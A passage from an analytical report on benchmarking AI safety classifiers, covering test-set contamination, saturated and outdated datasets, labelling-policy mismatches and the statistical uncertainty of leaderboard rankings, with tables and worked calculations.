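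| Aegis classifier (NVIDIA) | Unknown | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Hu |
| Iris Content Guard | Known, copies denied | Known, copies denied | Unknown | Unknown | Ovalle and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | *Qwen3Guard* |
| PolyGuard | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | *PolyGuard* |

Iris Content Guard is the only classifier in the table whose developers deny training on test items, and their denial covers only part of the training data. Ovalle and colleagues trained it partly on 106,978 records from WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0 and several other sources, after removing duplicates of public test items. They don't say how they matched the texts. They also don't mention the same check for the other 60,361 training records, some of which came from public safety training sets.

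Even if the check was perfect, Iris trained on the same kinds of text that appear in two of its tests, WildGuardTest and Aegis 2.0. However, a larger Reflection model labeled that training text under Reflection's policy, so Iris didn't learn the original annotators' decisions from it, which seems to reduce the advantage. With the original test labels, Iris leads the general-purpose model GLM-5.3-Flash by an average of 4.9 points on requests from WildGuardTest and Aegis 2.0, and by 2.4 points on HarmBench and OpenAI Moderation. With only four datasets, the 2.5-point difference between those leads could easily be chance. On Aegis 2.0, Iris scores 0.801, below Shieldstral's 0.840.

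### Tests on new prompts

If overlap inflates scores, classifiers should do worse on unpublished prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% correct on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, the largest drop of the ten. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B scored only 56.2% on the public prompts but fell less, to 49.7%. Young suggests that training data contamination may be one cause, and argues that classifiers should be judged mainly on how well they generalise.

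But the new set has a much smaller share of safe prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are safe, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that rarely flags anything gets most safe prompts right, but the new set has very few of them. Its accuracy would be lower on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both.

The table compares recall instead, calculated from Young's accuracy figures. It gives ranges because Young doesn't report how many of the 10 safe new prompts each classifier got right. Qwen3Guard's accuracy of 33.8% on the 145 new prompts means it got 49 right. Between 39 and 49 of those must be among the 135 harmful prompts, so its recall is between 29% and 36%.

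| Classifier | Drop in accuracy | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 45.6 points | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The drop is real for the three strongest classifiers. The different mix of prompts can explain nearly all of the drop for Llama Guard 3 8B, since the model catches about a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B has the smallest drop, but it catches only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flags about 26% of the safe ones. A classifier that guessed at random would show no drop, so choosing a classifier by the size of its drop, as Young's advice might lead a reader to do, would be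 a mistake.

The new prompts were also designed to be harder. Young describes the public prompts as explicitly harmful and easy to recognise, while the new ones put their requests in a plausible professional context.

The labels may also differ. One of the published examples is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many policies would allow. Young reports very high agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect). This suggests that they applied the study's rules consistently, but each classifier was trained to apply its own rules.

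Some evidence also points away from contamination as the main cause. Across all ten classifiers, the error rate was 57% on a public collection of real jailbreak prompts from 2022 and 2023, compared with 9% to 28% across JailbreakBench's categories. Both sets were public, so publication alone doesn't make prompts easy. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. The study does show that strong classifiers miss many indirect requests. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

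### A detector that went from perfect to zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop. The F1 of a detector called protectai-v2 fell from 1.000 on 50 test items to 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts. The paper presents this as evidence of memorisation, but the details don't fit that explanation well.

The 50 items came from the team's own private test set, so the detector's developers couldn't have copied them into its training data. But a language model wrote the items and, as Neves and colleagues acknowledge, may have reproduced well-known attack patterns, so the items could still have resembled the detector's training data in style. The 200 prompts came from a public benchmark, which Young includes among the public prompts on which classifiers do well.

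A mismatch between the detector and the test seems more likely. Protectai-v2 detects prompt injection, while JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly plain requests for something harmful. It flagged none of the harmful prompts and only about 1% of the safe ones. Semalith, another prompt-injection model, has a similar problem with general safety tests.

The score of zero is also doubtful. Neves and colleagues say they tried different cut-offs and reported the best F1. Half of the prompts are harmful, so a cut-off low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.667. Their own system, GuardNet, scores 0.714 on the same prompts, only slightly above 0.667, compared with 0.923 on the private set.

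In a cleaner experiment, cited by Neves and colleagues, Fomin compared detectors trained on part of every dataset with detectors trained without the dataset used for testing. Including that dataset raised the AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts, by up to 8.4 points. Both kinds of detector were tested on the same items, so harder prompts can't explain the difference.

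Training on a dataset doesn't always lead to a high score on it. An early version of GuardNet stayed at an F1 of about 0.65 on BeaverTails, one of its data sources, but reached about 0.95 on the others.

### Is it fair to train on a public split?

Researchers publish training splits so that others can use them. A developer who ignored WildGuardTrain or ToxicChat's training set might well build a worse product. A company whose users write prompts like those in ToxicChat benefits from a classifier trained on that dataset.

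Angulo and colleagues' definition supports this view. They count earlier access to data as contamination only when it lets a system reach its score by some route other than the ability the score is supposed to measure. A developer who trained on ToxicChat can fairly cite the classifier's ToxicChat score as evidence that it handles similar prompts well, but not as evidence that it generalises to unfamiliar ones.

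*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares four classifiers on eight benchmarks, and states that it includes an Aegis classifier because Aegis is also one of the benchmarks. Because of this disclosure, readers can treat that classifier's Aegis result as a test on familiar data.

This defence is convincing for a single score with a note beside it, but much weaker for a leaderboard's average, which combines familiar and unfamiliar datasets in one number without the note.

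### Separate scores, warnings and private tests

The most direct remedy is to report results with and without overlap. Hu's Safety-Flag, which runs all its classifiers on the same items, does this for the WildGuard and Aegis classifiers on the datasets that share their names. The four dedicated classifiers have an average calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 0.13 without the known overlaps and 0.125 with them. The overlap makes little difference here, as expected, since it affects only two of the 24 combinations of classifier and dataset.

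Separate reporting is harder on a leaderboard with many classifiers. Dropping a different dataset for each classifier would leave them with averages over different tests. Dropping every dataset that any developer has used would be fairer, but might leave none. In the table of eight classifiers above, each of the four test sets has at least one known overlap. Where enough datasets remain, a reasonable compromise would be to report two totals, one over every dataset and one over only those that no listed classifier is known to have trained on.

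Warnings like Mozilla.ai's take less work, but they need a third value, "unknown". The example in *Benchmarks & Model Cards* sets the contamination field to true for a detector trained on the dataset. On the classifier pages, an empty field could mean that someone checked and found no overlap or that nobody checked. The disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose accepts "unknown", which would be the accurate answer for many classifiers.

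They also had outside coders review 41 documents about AI evaluations, and no document addressed all five types of contamination. The coders often disagreed, with a median agreement of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The form will need clearer instructions before anyone can use it to compare developers.

Another option is to relabel existing data. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduces GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 items from nine datasets, which people relabelled under one set of categories. A classifier then gains less from having learned the original datasets' labelling rules. But the texts are unchanged, so memorising an item still helps whenever the new label matches the old one.

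Developers cannot copy test examples into their training data while the test set stays private. Angulo and colleagues describe five types of contamination and say that a private set removes only one, direct contamination. A classifier may still have learned from similar data, and the test's owner may have a classifier of its own, as HiveTrace does.

Reflection's private test shows that labelling rules can overlap even when the items don't. Ovalle and colleagues made sure that none of the three language models that labelled the test's responses had also labelled Iris's training data. But both the training data and the test follow Reflection's policy. A private test is more convincing when its owner has no classifier in the ranking and didn't take the labelling rules from anyone who does.

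Angulo and colleagues suggest checking whether a classifier relies on familiar patterns by changing the test items in ways that keep the right answer the same, such as replacing names or adding irrelevant details. The tester has to choose the changes before scoring and report results for both versions. If the score drops by more than chance would explain, that would be evidence, though not proof, that the classifier depends on the original wording. Unlike Young's comparison, this test keeps the labels and the mix of safe and unsafe items the same, so neither could explain the drop.

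## Old and saturated test sets

Keeping a test set private stops developers from copying it, but the test still goes out of date. Users' messages and chatbots' answers change, and companies revise their rules on what counts as unsafe while the labels stay the same. Classifiers also improve until they all score close to the maximum. The test is then saturated, meaning it no longer separates the strong classifiers from one another.

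Many comparisons from 2026 still rely on test sets from 2022 to 2024. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) and *ExpGuard* (2026) each introduce a classifier and test it partly on OpenAI's moderation set, ToxicChat and XSTest. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses ToxicChat, XSTest and HarmBench to test a system in which language models debate whether a text breaks a written policy. The table lists five older sets and some recent comparisons that use them.

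| Test set | Date | Text | Used in 2026 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 2022 | 1,680 examples labelled under OpenAI's moderation categories | Ovalle and colleagues, *Safety Reconstructed*, *ExpGuard*, Mistral |
| ToxicChat | 2023 | Real prompts to the online demo of a chatbot called Vicuna | Artificial Analysis, Oblakov and colleagues, Suleymanov and colleagues, Mistral |
| XSTest | 2023 | Prompts written by researchers | Artificial Analysis, Suleymanov and colleagues, *ExpGuard*, Mistral |
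| HarmBench | 2024 | 400 harmful requests | Harsh and colleagues, Ovalle and colleagues, Suleymanov and colleagues, Mistral |
| SimpleSafetyTests | By 2024 | A short list of harmful requests | Mistral |

OpenAI published its test set before releasing ChatGPT. Artificial Analysis uses two datasets from 2023 and one from 2024, but calls all three "current".

### Two weeks of prompts from 2023

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) samples prompts that people sent to the Vicuna demo between 30 March and 12 April 2023. It includes only the first message of each conversation and leaves out the few that weren't in English. It therefore has no long conversations, no records of AI agents using tools and almost nothing in other languages. Its jailbreaks, 1.75% of the items, are the ones people were trying in those two weeks.

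Toxic content in chatbot logs was already changing in 2023. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of ChatGPT conversations, reports that at first, in April and May 2023, the chatbot's messages were toxic more often than the users'. OpenAI's moderation tool classed 88.5% of the toxic user messages as sexual. If the Vicuna prompts from the same spring had a similar mix, recall on ToxicChat mostly measures how well a classifier detects sexual content.

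Attacks change even faster. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor keeps its classifier up to date. The company dealt with 15 new threats in two months. Some were familiar requests in a new form, such as classical Chinese or mathematical symbols. Others were ordinary-looking messages on subjects the classifier had never learned, such as gambling requests reported by a bank. A high score on ToxicChat is little evidence that a classifier can detect such threats.

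### Old labels under new rules

In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested both classifiers on its 2022 moderation set. It gave them its current internal policies, but adapted one to account for changes made after the set was labelled. Otherwise the classifiers would have lost points for correctly applying a rule that didn't exist at the time.

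The set has 522 harmful items. If a new policy allowed 50 of them and changed nothing else, a classifier that followed the new policy perfectly would flag the other 472. Its F1 against the old labels would be 2 × 472 / (522 + 472) = 0.950, five points below a perfect score.

The adjustment was reasonable, but it makes the F1 of 82.9% hard to compare with other results. OpenAI doesn't say which policy it adapted or publish the policy texts, so an outside tester can't repeat the evaluation exactly. Classifiers with a single built-in policy can't benefit from such an adjustment.

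Those built-in policies also change between versions. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), the Llama Guard family moved from Meta's early list of six harm categories to a list of 13 from MLCommons, an industry consortium. If a later Llama Guard scores better or worse than the first one on an old test set, the new categories may explain the difference as much as any change in skill.

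### One name, several versions

ToxicChat has two releases, known as 1123 and 0124 after their dates, and Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* keeps their scores separate. This is easy to do when a paper names the release it used. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), for example, states that it used release 1123, with 5,083 test prompts, and took its labels from the toxicity column. Artificial Analysis also used 5,083 prompts but doesn't name the release.

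Even a few changed labels can matter, because so few of the prompts are toxic. In an invented example, a classifier catches 285 of 356 toxic prompts and raises 71 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. If a new release relabels 25 of those false alarms as toxic, the classifier has caught 310 of 381 toxic prompts and raised 46 false alarms, for an F1 of 620 / 737 = 0.84. Relabeling only 0.5% of the prompts would move the classifier ahead of a rival that scored 0.82 on the old release, even though the classifier's answers didn't change.

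Some comparisons also use only part of the test set. To save work, Lin and colleagues treated 4,668 prompts with low scores from Google's Perspective tool as non-toxic without labelling them by hand. They labelled the other 5,687 themselves and scored classifiers only on the human-labelled part of the test half. That part should contain about 2,840 prompts, so the 2,853-prompt version in Mistral's comparison is probably this subset.

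The subset leaves out about 2,230 prompts, nearly all of them safe. Suppose a classifier catches 320 of the subset's 356 toxic prompts and wrongly flags 250 safe ones. Its F1 is 640 / 926 = 0.69. On the full test half, its F1 stays at 0.69 if it flags none of the extra prompts, but falls to 0.56 if it flags a tenth of them.

Published scores on ToxicChat do differ widely, as the F1 scores of two Meta classifiers show.

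| | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Oblakov and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Suleymanov and colleagues, sample of 270 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The release, the selection of prompts and the input format could all contribute, but we can't tell from the papers which did. In each of the first two rows, the classifiers are within four points of each other. But someone who copied one score from each row could put Llama Guard 4 ahead by 21 points or behind by 28.

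XSTest has a similar problem. Artificial Analysis uses the 450 XSTest prompts, while Ovalle and colleagues use a set of 446 AI responses with nearly the same name.

### Which sets have reached the ceiling

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares seven classifiers from other developers on several of these sets. The table shows their F1 scores on prompts.

| Classifier | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation |
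|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 100.0 | 98.7 | 71.5 | 74.1 |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 98.9 | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 99.5 | 99.0 | 53.8 | 79.5 |
| NemoGuard | 98.5 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 81.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 98.0 | 97.2 | 51.3 | 73.5 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 84.4 | 57.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 83.7 | 60.6 | 69.4 | 82.1 |

The SimpleSafetyTests scores are all consistent with a test set of 100 harmful prompts and no safe ones. On such a set, a score of 99.5 means one miss and 98.0 means four, so the top five classifiers differ by at most four prompts. HarmBench is nearly saturated too. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, two of the five leading classifiers caught all 103 HarmBench requests and the other three missed one each.

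Whether a test set is saturated depends on which classifiers are being compared. HarmBench still separates ShieldGemma from the others. Similarly, in Harsh and colleagues' tests, HarmBench had a large effective weight across all 14 classifiers but almost none among the top six.

Whether a test set is saturated also depends on what is being tested. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page marks the set as saturated, but the page's data come from chat models answering the prompts, not from classifiers labelling them. In the comparison by Suleymanov and colleagues, the nine dedicated classifiers' F1 scores on XSTest range from 0.15 to 0.93.

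Ovalle and colleagues claim more broadly that many models exceed 95% F1 on several public benchmarks, which are therefore approaching saturation. Their tables give this limited support, and only after they removed items whose labels conflict with Reflection's policy. After that filtering, 15 of the 70 scores (seven models on ten test sets) are above 0.95. Seven of those 15 are for HarmBench requests, which contain no safe items, and four are for XSTest responses. The best filtered score on OpenAI's moderation set is 0.900. With the original labels, only one of the 70 scores is above 0.95.

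### Does a score of 0.8 leave room for improvement?

With the original labels, average scores in the same comparison range from 0.69 to 0.82 on requests and from 0.72 to 0.85 on responses. This could mean that the tests are still hard, or that the classifiers follow different rules from the labels.

Different policies explain most of the gap on HarmBench. All seven models score below 0.80 on its 239 requests when they apply Reflection's policy, yet several older classifiers score 97 or more on HarmBench prompts with their own policies. After Ovalle and colleagues' filter removed 100 of the requests, all seven models scored at least 0.955. Reflection's policy has no category for copyright or for misinformation in general. Harsh and colleagues counted 100 copyright items and 65 misinformation items among HarmBench's original 400, so these subjects probably account for many of the removed requests.

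Scores on ToxicChat may have a ceiling well below 100. Qwen3Guard reaches 82.8 in its better mode, and OpenAI reports 81.3 for its internal Safety Reasoner. Toxic Chat T5 and MD-Judge reach 82.2 and 81.6 in GuardBench, although both were trained on ToxicChat's training set. Such similar scores from such different classifiers are striking, although the tests don't all use the same prompts or the same release of ToxicChat.

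The annotators' disagreements also suggest that a classifier that scores 0.82 may already match the labels about as well as a careful person would. In a trial on 720 prompts, Lin and colleagues report 96.11% agreement and a toxicity rate of 7.22%. If the agreement figure is an average over pairs of annotators, two annotators would disagree on about 28 prompts and each would mark about 52 as toxic. Scoring one against the other would give an F1 of (104 − 28) / 104 = 0.73. The final labels should be more reliable than one annotator's, because the team discussed conflicting labels until they agreed. Suleymanov and colleagues audited disputed ToxicChat labels and attribute the disputes mostly to differing objectives and noise, not to isolated mistakes.

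OpenAI's moderation set is harder to judge. Qwen3Guard's largest version scores 81.3 on it when borderline prompts count as safe and 68.8 when they count as unsafe, so the labeling rule matters. The Qwen Team suggests that some datasets label borderline prompts safe because the chatbot can still answer them safely, while others label them unsafe to stop them at the source. But the best score after Reflection's filtering is still 0.900. The low share of harmful items explains part of the remaining gap, since the best score rises to 0.936 when safe and harmful items are balanced. The rest may be due to items that are hard to classify.

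Filtering can't fully separate difficulty from disagreement either, because both language models that checked the label may be wrong on a hard item. In a separate check of Reflection's training labels, a jury of language models agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses.

### Do newer tests change the order?

*TRACE*, from August 2026, allows a fairly direct check. It has 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, with answers and reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Nine of its 18 classifiers also appear in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, although the versions of PolyGuard and NVIDIA's classifier may differ. The table compares seven of the nine by their average F1 on the report's seven older prompt sets and their F1 on TRACE, leaving out the two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard.

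| Classifier | Older prompt sets | TRACE prompts | TRACE reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 87.0 | 91.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (loose mode for older sets) | 86.3 | 88.4 | 75.7 |
| WildGuard | 85.8 | 86.4 | 59.6 |
| NVIDIA's classifier | 82.9 | 86.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4 | 73.1 | 63.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.9 | 66.5 | 50.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.4 | 60.5 | 59.0 |

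On TRACE's prompts, these seven classifiers rank in the same order as on the older sets. If the two smaller Qwen3Guard models are added, also in loose mode for the older sets, the two rankings differ in only one place. The smallest Qwen3Guard model beats NVIDIA's classifier on the older sets, 84.6 to 82.9, but is slightly behind it on TRACE, 85.5 to 86.0. The older sets would therefore have predicted TRACE's prompt ranking of these nine classifiers almost perfectly. On reasoning traces, WildGuard falls from third to fifth of the seven, and from seventh to 13th among all 18 classifiers. Octopus, which is missing from the older comparison, rises from 11th to third, and YuFeng-XGuard replaces PolyGuard as the leader. Across all 18, the rank correlation between prompts and traces is 0.80.

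The new kind of text therefore seems to matter more than the new date. But TRACE also has weaknesses. Three language models voted on the labels, and people intervened only when none of the models that voted for the winning label had quoted valid evidence. The unsafe prompts come mainly from a collection of attacks and the safe ones from WildChat, so classifiers may partly be telling the two sources apart.

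Qwen3GuardTest (Think), the Qwen Team's set of outputs from reasoning models, shows a similar effect. The version that Ovalle and colleagues use has 1,059 items. Among the seven outside classifiers, WildGuard ranks first on the average of the Qwen Team's six older response sets but fourth on this one. The rank correlation between that average and the new set is 0.64.

Reflection's private test also has a different winner from the public sets. Shieldstral ranks first of seven on the public requests with their original labels, but last on Reflection's own requests. Among the other six, only DeepSeek and GLM swap places. The private test follows Reflection's policy, so the change in ranking probably comes from different rules rather than from the age of the public sets.

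Unfamiliar subjects can have a much larger effect. *ExpGuard* adds a test set on finance, medicine and law. OpenAI's moderation tool has an F1 of 79.0 out of 100 on OpenAI's 2022 set but 0.5 on the *ExpGuard* prompts. On those same prompts, Llama Guard scores 59.3 and NVIDIA's stricter variant of it scores 82.9, a gap of 23.6 points. The gap between these two models is only 3.4 points on GuardBench's English prompts.

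Other new tests cover tasks that the older sets leave out. *UniGuard* (2026) uses ATBench, in which a classifier has to read the full record of an agent's work, including tool calls and their results. An agent may do something unsafe three steps after a request that looks harmless, and a ranking based only on prompts doesn't measure how well classifiers detect this.

Ming and colleagues released the closest thing to a refreshed test, a collection of nine sets covering six threats that Sangfor met in production. Sangfor's small classifier beats larger fixed ones on these sets, but Sangfor had just trained it for those threats, so the result doesn't show that it would handle a new threat better. The sets are now public and will age like other test sets.

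### Reasons to keep the old sets

Researchers can check their results on an old test set against earlier work, which they can't do with a newly built private one. *CantTalkAboutThis* reports an F1 of 0.55 for the original Llama Guard on ToxicChat, and Bassani and Sanchez report 0.561, both on 5,083 prompts. Such close agreement between separate teams suggests that both ran the test properly.

The flaws of an old set are also better known. ToxicChat, for example, is known to contain mostly safe messages, almost all in English and labelled under fairly permissive rules. It also contains messages that real people sent to a chatbot, which are hard to replace with invented ones. Researchers can also put old sets to new uses. *Safety Reconstructed* reveals XSTest prompts to classifiers bit by bit to find when each classifier judges a prompt unsafe.

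A saturated set is still useful for checking that nothing has broken. Ming and colleagues rerun established tests after each update to make sure that adapting the classifier to a new threat hasn't weakened it elsewhere. Qwen3Guard's recall of 55% on StrongREJECT looked suspicious because most of the other leading classifiers had 100% recall.

A saturated set can serve this purpose without being included in the average. OpenAI did something similar with an in-house test of how chat models respond to harmful requests. It added a harder version based on conversations closer to real use and still published scores on the saturated version, which it said it would soon drop. On non-violent wrongdoing, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b gave acceptable answers 98.2% of the time on the old test and 58.5% on the new one. A classifier leaderboard could likewise report SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench as minimum requirements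 and rank classifiers on the sets that still separate them.

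## How much of a lead is noise

Even when a test set still separates strong classifiers, part of the gap between them is luck. A different sample of prompts from the same source would have changed the scores slightly, and a different choice of component datasets would have changed the average. Adding prompts reduces only the sampling error. GuardBench has 30,852 English prompts, so sampling error typically shifts an accuracy of 85% by only about 0.2 points. But leaving the translated prompts out of the average moves MD-Judge from eleventh place to fifth.

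### The error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. The standard error measures how far a score on the drawn items typically strays from the score on the whole population. For a recall of r on n unsafe items,

standard error = √(r(1 − r) / n).

An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score contains the population value about 95% of the time. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard caught 84 of StrongREJECT's 154 harmful requests, a recall of 0.545. Its standard error is √(0.545 × 0.455 / 154) = 0.040, so the interval runs from 0.47 to 0.62. The interval is wide, but the other five leading classifiers caught all 154 requests, so an unlucky draw of prompts doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's low score.

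Recall is calculated only from the unsafe items, so even a large dataset can measure it imprecisely. ToxicChat has 5,083 test prompts, but only about 356 are unsafe, so a recall of 0.80 on it has a standard error of 0.021. In HiveTrace's set of 945 AI responses, only 61 are unsafe. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's measured recall on that set is 0.836, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.93.

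GuardRate publishes no confidence intervals or sample sizes, and HiveTrace warns on its methodology page that small ranking differences may be statistically insignificant. Without those numbers, readers can't work out which differences are too small to be significant. In the September 2026 comparison that used GuardRate's formula, HiveTrace's own model was 0.0012 ahead of the fourth-place model. If the 945 responses were one of the 19 groups, three more misses would have put it behind that model.

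### Intervals for an average of F1 scores

The formula above works for recall, accuracy and the false-positive rate. F1 has no equally simple formula because it depends on several counts, and an average of F1 scores is even more complicated. The usual solution is the bootstrap. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) describes how to apply it to an average over several datasets.

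For the Artificial Analysis comparison, a tester would draw 450 prompts at random from XSTest's 450, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. The tester would do the same for ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, compute the three F1 scores and average them. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. Ranking the classifiers in each repetition also gives a range of plausible ranks.

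Longjohn and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the rankings on VTAB, a benchmark of 19 image tasks. The top two models averaged 68.0% and 67.6%, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.1 to 0.8 points, so either could be the better one. The third-place ranking was secure. Because the leaderboard had published only accuracies, the researchers had to simulate item-level results that matched them. Outsiders would face the same problem with most safety leaderboards.

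They also warn that two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, and that overlap is commonly mistaken for a lack of difference. Suppose both scores have a standard error of s and the errors are independent. The intervals stop overlapping only at a gap of 3.92s, but the difference has a standard error of √2 × s, so a gap of 2.77s is already significant at the 5% level. Comparisons should therefore use the interval for the difference.

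In an equal-weight average, one small dataset can contribute nearly all of the standard error. Qwen3Guard's average recall over Harsh and colleagues' four datasets has a standard error of about 0.010. Almost all of this comes from StrongREJECT, whose own standard error of 0.040 is divided by 4 in the average. The other three datasets contain 43,239 unsafe items and add very little to the error.

Longjohn and colleagues suggest reducing this problem with a Bayesian model, which combines the results with prior assumptions about each model's ability. In their simulated example, the bootstrap can't separate two models, but the Bayesian method correctly identifies the better one. However, their prior assumptions already put that model's accuracy at 52.5% and the other's at 50%, each with the weight of 4,000 earlier answers. Using such assumptions on a leaderboard would partly determine the ranking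 before the models were tested.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same items

Some prompts are hard for every classifier. If a test happens to contain many of them, all the scores fall, but the differences between them change much less. Miller therefore recommends comparing two models item by item.

Let d be the share of items on which exactly one of two classifiers is right. Items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the lead, so

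standard error of the lead = √((d − lead²) / n).

Suppose one classifier is right on 85% of items and another on 80%, and exactly one of the two is right on 15% of items. If both are tested on the same 450 items, the standard error of the 5-point lead is 1.8 points. If each were tested on its own sample of 450 items, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

The same reasoning shows how many items a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of declaring a gap where there is none, Miller's formula becomes approximately

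n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / gap².

For a gap of 5 points and d = 0.15, this gives 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.0025 = 470 items. With separate samples, each classifier would need about 900. In the table, d stays at 0.15 and the gap varies.

| Gap in accuracy | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 118 |
| 5 points | 470 |
| 3 points | 1,307 |
| 2 points | 2,940 |
| 1 point | 11,760 |

XSTest has 450 prompts, slightly too few to detect a 5-point gap. Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, based on a similar calculation for a 3-point gap. A software library described in *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

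A small lead can mean little, as Ovalle and colleagues' private test of 3,195 requests shows. Iris Content Guard ranks first with an F1 of 88.8%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash second with 88.5%. The published F1 scores and false-positive counts imply that Iris made about 338 mistakes and DeepSeek about 336. DeepSeek was therefore right slightly more often, and Iris ranks first only because F1 weighs false positives and false negatives differently.

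Iris's lead is far more solid when each model may flag at most 5% of safe requests. It catches 1,162 of the 1,479 harmful requests, and the runner-up, Qwen3.8-27B, catches 978. Ovalle and colleagues first set the cut-offs on the same items they scored, which can inflate a model's result. They then repeated the test over 20 random splits, setting the cut-offs on one part of the data and scoring the models on the rest. Iris caught the most harmful requests in every split, and no model's result changed by more than 1.2 points.

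Comparing classifiers item by item makes leaderboards harder to present. The error in a lead depends on how often the two classifiers disagree, so a single error bar per model can't in general serve for every comparison, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out. A table giving the error for each pair of classifiers would work, as would publishing every verdict so that readers can compare the classifiers they care about.

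### Repeated items and many comparisons

All these formulas assume the items are independent. GuardBench's translations aren't, since a classifier that mislabels a request in French may well mislabel it in Spanish. If a classifier always gave the same verdict on all five versions of a prompt, counting them separately would make the standard error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The bootstrap can correct for this by resampling each prompt and its translations together as one cluster.

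Miller found that this correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages, and tripled it on a reading test with many questions per passage. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

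Long leaderboards also make false discoveries more likely. The 35 classifiers that Oblakov and colleagues compared make 595 pairs. If all 35 were equally good, about 30 pairs would still show a significant difference at the 5% level. The *evalci* library corrects for this across every pair, even if a tester might prefer to report only some of them.

A classifier can also answer the same item differently on a second run. This seems to matter little for models that always pick their most likely answer. Hu ran 25 combinations of model and dataset with three random seeds each, and the standard deviation of the error rate was usually zero and never above 1.2 points. Classifiers that write out their reasoning before a verdict may vary more.

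### Removing one dataset at a time

None of this accounts for the choice of datasets. A simple check is leave-one-out, which removes each dataset in turn and ranks the classifiers again. The table shows the results for Shieldstral's narrow lead over Iris on the original labels of four public request sets. Both averages are recalculated from Ovalle and colleagues' F1 scores for each dataset.

| Dataset removed | Shieldstral | Iris Content Guard | Leader |
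|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.819 | 0.816 | Shieldstral |
| WildGuardTest | 0.795 | 0.791 | Shieldstral |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.812 | 0.821 | Iris |
| HarmBench | 0.827 | 0.830 | Iris |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.842 | 0.822 | Shieldstral |

Removing either Aegis 2.0 or HarmBench puts Iris first. Without Aegis 2.0, for example, Iris averages (0.890 + 0.774 + 0.798) / 3 = 0.821.

Shieldstral is level on WildGuardTest, ahead by 0.039 on Aegis 2.0 and by 0.022 on HarmBench, and behind by 0.048 on OpenAI Moderation. These margins add up to a lead of 0.013. Removing either Aegis 2.0 or HarmBench reverses the order, because Shieldstral's lead on each is larger than that total.

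The HarmBench margin could also be due to chance. The F1 scores imply that Shieldstral caught 158 of the 239 requests and Iris caught 151. If exactly one of them was right on 15% of the requests, or 36, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about √36 = 6 requests. If Shieldstral had missed about five more, Iris would have the higher average across all four datasets.

Removing any single dataset leaves most of the other places unchanged. GLM-5.3-Flash stays third of seven, and the two versions of GPT-OSS-Safeguard stay sixth and seventh. DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-27B, in fourth and fifth place, are only 0.002 apart and swap when either WildGuardTest or HarmBench is removed.

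### Why Safety-Flag's ranking doesn't change

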